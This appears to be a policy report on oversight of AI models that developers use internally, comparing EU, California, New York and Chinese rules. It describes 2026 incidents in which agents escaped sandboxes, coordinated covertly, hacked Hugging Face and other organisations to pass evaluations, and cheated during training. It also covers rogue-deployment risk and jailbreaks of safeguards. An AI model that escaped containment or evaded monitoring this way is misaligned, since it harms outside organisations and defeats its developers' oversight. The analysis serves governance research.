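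Companies normally have an engineer review the code a model writes, but an engineer can only read so much code carefully. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose what share of the changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and how. This is one of four priorities they chose from a much longer list. Withholding access altogether would be safer, but an agent that cannot start an experiment is of little use as a research assistant.

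A model that helps train its successor can pass on a fault. Suppose a model writes part of the program that scores its successor's answers during training, and the program mistakenly gives high marks to answers that only look complete. The successor learns to produce such answers, and later it helps train another model. By the time someone notices the problem, the original mistake may have been made two models earlier.

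Sabotage would require a model to pursue a goal its developers had not chosen and conceal that it was doing so, which researchers call scheming. The model could then distort safety research, leave weaknesses in the company's code or tamper with a successor's training data. None of the companies has reported that this happened in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI did report milder misbehavior during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Agents increasingly cheated by probing parts of the system that were off limits, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in later evaluations.

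The best outside evidence on internal agents comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and shared unpublished information about how they used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not find that any agents had set up a lasting one. The conclusion is serious mainly because it concerns models that already existed and because METR also examined the companies' own monitoring.

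Anthropic let David Rein, a METR researcher, spend three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities.

Someone could also steal a model's weights before its release and run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can tell its staff to stop using a model, but the stored weights will still be worth stealing. Safety tests just before a public launch do not address this risk, because the weights may have existed for months by then.

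Even a company can struggle to find every copy of its own models. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the Hugging Face incident and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Foreign reviewers who relied on a company's inventory of its models could miss any that the company had overlooked.

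Just Security mentions reports in April 2026 that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models. They could use the models but did not necessarily have copies of them, and nobody has reported a theft of Mythos Preview's weights.

Company insiders are a different problem because they have authorized access. An employee with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a crime. Stix and colleagues also worry that an employee could alter the next model's training so that it, and perhaps its successors, stay secretly loyal to that employee. They also describe a more gradual danger, in which a company gains great economic and political power from systems that nobody outside knows about. These scenarios depend on models more capable than those of 2025, and the last one is hard to test against evidence.

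Measures against theft can make misuse by insiders harder to detect. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the research model behind the July incident. This left fewer accounts for a thief to attack, but also fewer colleagues who might notice an insider misusing the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use each internal model, and how senior they are.

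A period of internal use can also make a model safer for the public. Staff may find a fault that would otherwise reach millions of people, and it is easier to withdraw a model from a few hundred colleagues than from every customer. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, rather than skipping internal use altogether. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, setting aside 24 hours to test its behaviour before most staff could use it. A day is a short time, but the company did treat internal release as a separate decision from public release.

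### How much of the work models now do

The developers publish some figures on how much AI contributes to their work. All the figures are self-reported, and the companies sell the tools that the figures show to be useful.

Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei that the share at Anthropic was about 90%. In June 2026 Anthropic said more precisely that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The lower figure probably reflects a different way of counting, since nothing else suggests that Anthropic's engineers have gone back to writing more of the code themselves.

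The share of code is a weak measure of research because a thousand lines of routine software count for more than ten lines that contain a new idea. Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the estimates warrant some caution.

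In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. The system handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted between four and eight hours.

Charnock and colleagues report Anthropic's disclosure that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has still found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings could be correct, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in one day instead of four may still have to wait three weeks for the chips to run it. Some of the extra output may also be work nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

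Of these figures, the pace of progress matters most for risk, because it indicates how soon the next dangerous capability may arrive. It is also the hardest for an outsider to calculate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal work. A sudden rise could show that automation was speeding up. They acknowledge that rivals who saw the figure might rush to catch up, so they propose giving the details only to regulators or trusted auditors.

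They also think developers have little incentive to mislead in such reports, because a false statement would leave a written record. That is true, but the record helps only if someone later has enough access to discover that the statement was false.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

The clearest older example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but did not present it publicly until 2024. Stix and colleagues praise that delay as cautious. A long gap is therefore not a sign of bad behaviour, and a rule that pushed companies to release models sooner could do harm.

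There is less evidence on recent models because companies seldom say in launch announcements when their staff first used a model. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic announced the model in April. The test probably came at least several weeks before the announcement, but this does not show when staff began using the model for ordinary work.

The date would be hard to define anyway. Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep adjusting an internal system and connecting it to other systems without producing the fixed versions that customers need. The model staff used in February may differ a good deal from the one on sale in April.

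Some models have no release date to measure from. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026 it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving a model protects customers, but does not by itself determine whether the company's staff can keep using it.

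Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer than customers would pay for it, and because selling a model also gives competitors access to it. They cite Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent AI, so any earlier models would presumably stay inside the company. The argument is plausible, but the largest developers have continued to release powerful models in quick succession. They need the revenue, and a company that stopped selling would lose customers to its rivals.

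### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had stopped the attack but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its internal research model and, to a lesser extent, of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. They reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems and took some private data and code.

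The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, saying the activity was unethical.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Agents began leaving each other messages during training runs in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity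 took down one of OpenAI's internal services. Staff found the intrusion the next day, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, although the people leading the response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

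OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be right, though a pattern is easier to detect after an investigation has shown what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they did not act on one on 27 June.

OpenAI's account is detailed and often unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable. But OpenAI published it before finishing a review of how its staff had responded to the early signs, so the account is least complete on who knew what.

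Outside researchers checked some of the rest. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board during the week of the breach. Mission Local reports that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

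Their investigation had the narrow purpose of understanding how the models behaved. Redwood Research's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. That period began a month after OpenAI's internal team saw the first signs and ended before OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would need much more, including letting investigators run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

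### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The earliest case dated from April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions that Meta disclosed a similar case around the same time.

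OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The agent did very little compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but the incident happened two months later, while OpenAI was strengthening its controls to prevent this kind of escape.

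On 25 September OpenAI also announced the first results of a wider review of its models' behaviour online. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that the company had contacted dozens of organisations about harmful or unexpected activity during training and evaluation. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were affected. In some cases models had bypassed access controls or used exposed login details, while in others they had only cluttered a public website with messages.

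The table shows who knew about each incident and when. "Not established" means only that the date or the person is unclear. A company may well have told a government privately.

| Incident | Stage of development | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Evaluation, with earlier signs in training | Hugging Face detected the break-in; OpenAI's monitoring later flagged activity on its own systems | 20 July, though a team saw related behaviour in late May | By 16 July from Hugging Face, which did not know the source; OpenAI's first contact is undated | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
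| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Evaluation, from April | Not established | Not established, but by 30 July | Not established | 30 July |
| September training run (OpenAI) | Training | OpenAI, which stopped the run | Between 20 and 25 September | Not established | By 25 September |
| Other websites, some of them governmental (OpenAI) | Training and evaluation | OpenAI, in a review of past activity | Not established; the review was continuing in late September | Not established; OpenAI was notifying affected organisations in stages | 25 September |

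It is uncertain when the American government learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Standard only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities (*OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). An unnamed person said the company had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. A California official later said the breach fell below the threshold for a mandatory report under the state's frontier AI law.

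OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting of related behaviour to connect its agents with the breach, and one more day to announce its role. A shorter deadline for reporting confirmed incidents would therefore have changed very little. Earlier action would have required somebody in May or June to recognise that agents passing each other notes was a safety problem and to tell people with the authority to stop the run.

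People outside OpenAI learned about the breach when they did because the agents attacked a company with good security. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published an account before OpenAI knew it was involved. A small charity might not have noticed the intrusion. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, as they did on 4 July, outsiders would have had nothing to detect.

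### Incidents that nobody has reported

No count can include incidents that companies have not discovered or have chosen not to disclose, and even the known total depends on what one counts. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's Frontier Risk Report, says that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overreached or otherwise misbehaved inside the four participating companies. Most of these were presumably much less serious than the Hugging Face breach. Counting them all equally would exaggerate the problem, but leaving them out would hide the kind of behaviour that came before the breach.

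The figures are even less useful for comparing companies. OpenAI has more incidents in the table than Anthropic, but it has also published a long technical report, let in outside investigators and searched its past records for more cases. A developer that kept few records of its training runs would find few incidents and could truthfully report that it knew of none. Silence from other developers is therefore weak evidence that their models have behaved better, whether they are in the United States, China or anywhere else.

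Foreign reviewers would learn more by asking a regulator how companies look for such behaviour than how many cases it has on file. They could ask which training runs, evaluations and internal uses the companies monitor, how long they keep the records, and who can stop a run at night or at the weekend. OpenAI's monitoring was good in some of these areas, but the breach began in one it did not cover.

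## How far civilian AI laws reach internal use

A company may have to tell a regulator about a model that only its own staff use, depending on where the company operates and how officials read the law. California and New York mention internal use in their statutes. The EU's AI Act does not, and it can reasonably be read as either covering internal use or leaving it out. China's main rules on generative AI start to apply when a company offers a service to the public.

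### Research and "own use" in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer can therefore end the exempt period without selling anything, by giving its staff a working system to use in their jobs, even if it tries to treat everything they do with the unreleased model as development.

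Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the two provisions apply in sequence. Article 2(8) exempts at least some of the experiments, training and testing that come first, and the Act applies once staff put the system to real use. Recital 25 supports this reading because it preserves the duty to comply when a system that comes out of research goes into service.

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, only when a company places them on the market. A model used only inside a company can still be covered, because Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much research until someone connects it to tools, code and computers, so Pistillo thinks most serious internal use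 would count.

Another sentence in the same recital supports the opposing view, and Pistillo discusses it only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's expenses would presumably be exempt. The exemption is less clear for a model that writes training code for the next commercial model. The company could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers managed without it last year, while the AI Office could argue that the next product depends on the model's work. This seems the weakest point in Pistillo's reading, and it concerns the internal use that researchers worry about most.

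Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the system and its output. If an American developer's staff in Paris use an internal coding agent, the developer is arguably putting it into service in the EU. If only the staff in San Francisco use it, the Act could still apply under Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of European colleagues using a research result that an American system produced. A developer could try to avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its results away from its European offices.

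A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It still applies once a system is in use, so a developer would have good reason to argue that it covers automated AI research. The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 distinguishes it from research aimed at products.

Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law, REACH, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research helps to develop a product or scale up its production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, but a model that improves the company's training methods would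 not.

The analogy is helpful but loose. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and that a discovery made with no product in mind may still end up in the next model. The word "solely" probably matters more than anything in the chemicals law, because few frontier models have only one purpose.

Pistillo's analysis first appeared as a memorandum from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's coverage an open question, but later describes a "clear-cut rule" that internal deployment triggers the Act. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, it is safer to treat coverage as an open question. Pistillo revised the analysis in May 2026, two months before the EU amended Article 2, so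 anyone relying on it should check the Act's current text.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives signatories a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is more explicit than the Act about internal use, and its definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, and protect the model against insiders and against attempts by models to copy themselves or sabotage the work. They must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

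The Code requires signatories to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Kwon and Casper, this duty can apply even if the company never releases the model.

However, the Code cannot bring a model under the Act if the Act does not cover it. Signatories must give the AI Office the main document, a detailed Model Report, when they place a model on the market. Before then, the Office mainly has the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. If Pistillo is right, the Model Report is due when staff start using the model for real work. If he is wrong, it could arrive months later, or never if the model stays inside the company.

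The AI Office might learn of a model sooner under Article 52. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. But the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research or prototyping before they are marketed, so a provider could also argue that it need not notify the Commission about a model at that stage.

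The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine those providers starting a year later.

### California's confidential summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

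Each of these large developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The summaries cover only what the company has chosen to assess. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law makes a company follow its published plan but sets no minimum standard for the plan.

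An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. Another California Legislature analysis lists amendments that removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The final law exempts the summaries from requests under the state's Public Records Act.

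California's frontier model law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something strange might not qualify.

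A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. The developer must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. The narrow definition of such an incident covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The narrowness of the definition probably explains why a California official could say that the Hugging Face breach did not require a report.

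### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The two laws impose almost identical duties on internal use, including the published framework and the confidential summaries.

Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps only after a company recognises an incident as critical. New York also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. Unlike California, New York has no special protection for whistleblowers.

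The act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A San Francisco company with no staff or computers in the state could use a model internally without the act covering that model, even if the company sold other models to New Yorkers.

The amendments create an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make rules and enforce the act as broad. The rulemaking power could matter a great deal for internal use, because the department can clarify a vague duty through rules, without new legislation.

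### Audits, a federal bill and China

Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to verify the confidential summaries, but Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement. For internal use, the value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can examine unreleased models and the records of how staff use them. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework is weak.

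In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would go further in one respect. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill's definition of "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody. A developer that refused to cooperate could lose the right to release its model, but that would be little threat if it never planned to release the model.

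China's generative AI rules cover a model only once a company offers it to the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

Other Chinese laws do apply inside companies. The 2023 measures on ethics in science and technology cover research itself, and require outside experts to check the ethics review for a few listed kinds of AI. Cybersecurity and data laws also apply to a company's internal networks. A foreign reviewer who read only the generative AI rules would underestimate what Chinese officials can ask about. However, the ethics measures were not written for dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, and might not produce a record of such a capability.

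### What has changed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper compared the EU, California, New York and federal texts as they stood in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover. They rely on assessments at fixed points in time, although internal systems keep changing. Regulators also often need to know that a system exists before they can use their powers to ask about it.

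The main American example of unclear scope is the word "extensively", which neither California nor New York defines. It might refer to the number of staff who use a model, the hours they use it or how much the company relies on the results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* shows that New York's March amendments kept the wording. The state's new office could now try to define it by rule.

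The gap is a little smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. The undefined word determines when a company must review its safeguards before using a model, but it does not appear in the duty to send summaries, which covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that claimed its use was not extensive would still have to send a summary of any assessment it had made.

Kwon and Casper mostly follow Pistillo on the EU, so the two analyses should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Pistillo's May revision still left the question open.

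Delaney and colleagues propose a clearer test in their guide, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published in April 2026. An internal system would need a report if it posed a higher risk than anything the developer had released. The risk could be higher because the system was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a new training method that made its behaviour harder to check. Under this test, nobody has to decide where research ends and deployment begins, but the developer still has to compare the risks, and it has an interest in the result.

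Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could instead base these duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive computers. Another possibility is to start the duties once a company has used a set amount of computation to run a model. That threshold would be easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model that summarises documents all day and miss a dangerous one that staff use for an hour.

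The finding about changing systems also holds up. California and New York require companies to state which model changes would call for a new disclosure, but let each company choose its criteria. The EU's Code requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds, such as when the model gets new tools or more computation. This trigger suits internal use better than a fixed date, though a developer could still call each small change immaterial.

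Under the guide's proposal, a developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a full update if a change seriously weakened its argument that internal use is safe. If the change only partly weakened the argument, the developer would send an update on whatever had changed. The developer would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up.

Delaney and colleagues also say the argument should explain whether the model has the means, tendency and opportunity to do serious harm. The developer would answer the same questions about employees who might misuse the model. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to be the first to fail as models improve. The developer would also have to set out the best case against its own conclusion.

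The guide is a good template and draws on reports that Anthropic already publishes, but it comes from a think tank, and no regulator has to accept it. Charnock and colleagues, writing in the same month, found that neither SB 53 nor the Code specified which facts about internal use a company should disclose. Companies can voluntarily fill that gap by following the guide.

Kwon and Casper argue that an official cannot demand information about a system without authority over it, and cannot establish that authority without the information. This is convincing for an unknown company but less so for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because any regulator knows that they exist and probably have unreleased models. An official can write to them and ask what those models are.

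New York's register will help identify obscure companies, but it lists developers, not their models. The confidential summaries might reveal that a model exists, but the states don't ask for the test results behind them. If a summary described a model as low-risk, an official would have little to check that claim against.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where a company gives the US Food and Drug Administration its trial plans before testing a drug on people, so the regulator can tell when results are late or missing. An AI regulator that first learns of a model from a summary of its risks has no earlier plan to check the summary against.

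### Voluntary testing before release

Government institutes see some models that regulators do not. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their public release. The British institute has tested unreleased models on a similar voluntary basis.

Both companies have also given the two institutes non-public versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found ways to break them, including hidden instructions, messages in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's refusals on many subjects. The companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards. This arrangement shows that a developer can share sensitive material with a government without publishing it.

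These arrangements centre on public release. Their announced terms do not require a company to tell an institute when its staff start using a model, or to give testers access before then. The institute may first see a model near the end of its internal use, when the company has already decided to sell it. OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident was never going to be released publicly, so no release could have prompted a test.

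Testing an unreleased model can still reveal something about internal risk. If testers find that it is very good at hacking, it probably already was when staff were using it the week before. But to judge the internal deployment, they would need different information, such as which computers the model could reach, who reviewed the code it wrote and whether anyone monitored its agents overnight. An institute could ask a company to provide this information. METR obtained some of it from four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but had no more power to require it than the institutes do.

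### Five months with a changing model

Suppose an American company with offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris finishes a new frontier model early in 2027. Its staff in all three cities start using the model on 1 February to write code and run experiments. Engineers change it every week, and the company releases it on 1 July. The company is large enough to face the heaviest duties in both California and New York, and it has signed the EU's Code.

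A five-month period of internal use is plausible, since OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for slightly longer, but some recent periods have been shorter. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

On 12 April the engineers allow the model to start training runs without human approval. On 17 May one of its agents gets around a limit on internet access and enters another firm's server. Staff stop it within an hour, and nobody is hurt.

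The company sends summaries to California and New York at the end of March and the end of June. The March summary may be accurate, but it describes the model before it had permission to start training runs. Unless the company's own criteria treat that permission as a substantial change, the company doesn't have to tell either state about it for 11 weeks, during which its engineers change the model another 11 times.

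The company might not report the May incident to either state. If it decided that the agent's behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, it would have to notify New York within three days and California within 15. If it judged the incident an ordinary security failure, it could mention it in the June summary or leave it out.

The EU's position depends on whether use by the Paris staff puts the system into service.

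| Who receives information | While only staff use the model | When the company releases it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries in March and June; an incident report if the company judges the May event critical | Public transparency report |
| New York's new office | The same summaries and a faster incident deadline; its register already lists the company | Public transparency report |
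| EU AI Office, if internal use counts | Model Report around 1 February; updates after material changes; a report on any serious incident | An up-to-date Model Report |
| EU AI Office, if internal use does not count | The company's general framework, and perhaps notice that the model passed the computation threshold | First Model Report |
| American and British institutes | Whatever the company offers, perhaps a version to test in June | Possibly further access by agreement |

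A Chinese company with the same history would not have to file anything under the generative AI rules during the five months. It would complete the security assessment and filing when it prepared to offer the model to the public in China.

If the American company followed the guide by Delaney and colleagues, the two states would know much more. They would receive a full safety argument when staff began using the model, an update by 26 April about the new permission, and another after the May incident. The existing laws would allow the company to do all this but would not require it.

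Foreign reviewers visit California the following autumn and see only procedures: a statute that explicitly mentions internal use, a secure way to submit summaries, and a log showing that both summaries arrived on time. They cannot read the summaries. The law lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. The reviewers would probably rate the system highly, which would be fair given what they saw, but they would not know that the March summary was out of date within two weeks or that the May incident had happened.

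New York would do slightly better because of its register and shorter deadline, although neither changed what officials learned about this model. The EU would look worse because, if the AI Office had no Model Report until July, the reviewers could not tell whether the company had broken the law or the law had not applied. They might rank the EU below California even though the AI Office can demand more detailed documents about the models it covers.

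The reviewers could find part of the problem without reading anything secret. When the company released the model in July, it might have published the date its staff first used it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. The reviewers could compare that date with the regulator's log, then ask officials how many versions of the model the March summary covered and whether anyone had asked the company.

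## How much frontier-AI risk falls outside a review

Two searches of research papers found no estimate of how much frontier-AI risk a peer review of civilian regulators would miss, though one may exist elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* are two of the broadest surveys of AI governance, but neither could supply an estimate because both leave out military AI.

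Most of the numbers in an estimate would be guesses, but the arithmetic is simple, and a worked example at least shows which guesses matter.

### What an estimate would measure

The risk that falls outside a review is a share of total expected harm. To estimate the total, an analyst would list the ways frontier AI in one country could hurt people over, say, the next five years, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results. The share outside the review is the portion that comes from AI that reviewers learn too little about to judge whether the regulator handled it properly.

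Unlikely disasters weigh heavily in such a sum. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Two analysts who agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore reach very different totals if one puts the chance at 1% and the other at one in a million.

The harm can come from public civilian use, internal use or military use. Internal use here includes training and evaluation, since several of the 2026 incidents began there, and military use includes intelligence work.

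Some harm is hard to assign to either internal or public use because it begins in one and occurs in the other. If a model introduces a fault while helping to train its successor, the fault may hurt nobody until customers use the successor. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's choices about its internal systems determine which products exist later, and how soon. The example below assigns such harm to internal use, because the regulator would have had to look there to prevent it.

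Military harm needs a different rule for what counts, because armies use weapons to cause harm on purpose. Enemy casualties would dominate the total if all of them counted, but excluding them all would leave out unlawful attacks. A workable rule might count accidents, unlawful attacks, unintended escalation and the theft or misuse of military models.

### An illustrative calculation

For each kind of use, the calculation multiplies three fractions: the share of harm caused by AI within the civilian regulator's remit, the share of that harm caused by AI the regulator knows enough about to act on, and the share of that smaller amount caused by AI the regulator shows to the reviewers. All the numbers are invented.

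| Kind of use | Within the remit | Seen by the regulator | Seen by the reviewer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public civilian use | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.456 |
| Internal use | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| Military use | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The fractions for public use assume a country with a broad AI law, a competent regulator and some files too confidential to show foreign reviewers. The fractions for internal use are lower because the law may be unclear about such use and companies may report it late. A fraction of zero is slightly too low for military use because, when an army uses a public model, the regulator's file on that model may describe a fault that the army's copy shares.

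Suppose that public use accounts for 50% of expected harm, internal use for 35% and military use for 15%. The reviewers would see 0.5 × 0.456 plus 0.35 × 0.105, or about 26%, and miss 74%. The part outside the regulator's remit would be 28%. The next table repeats the calculation for two other splits and breaks down what the reviewers miss by reason.

| Public / internal / military share of harm | Outside the remit | Within the remit but unseen by the regulator | Known to the regulator but not shown to reviewers | Total that reviewers miss |
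|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 28% | 27% | 19% | 74% |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 13.5% | 23% | 26% | 62% |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 46% | 28% | 11% | 86% |

Because of rounding, the columns do not always add up exactly to the total.

### Which guesses matter most

With the 50/35/15 split, the military exemption accounts for 15 of the 28 percentage points outside the remit, but for a smaller share of the 74 points that reviewers miss in total. Internal use contributes 31 of those, public use 27 and military use 15.

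With the 80/15/5 split, about 43 of the 62 percentage points that reviewers miss come from public use, mainly because of confidentiality. If reviewers could read every file the regulator held on public models, they would miss 38% of the risk instead of 62%.

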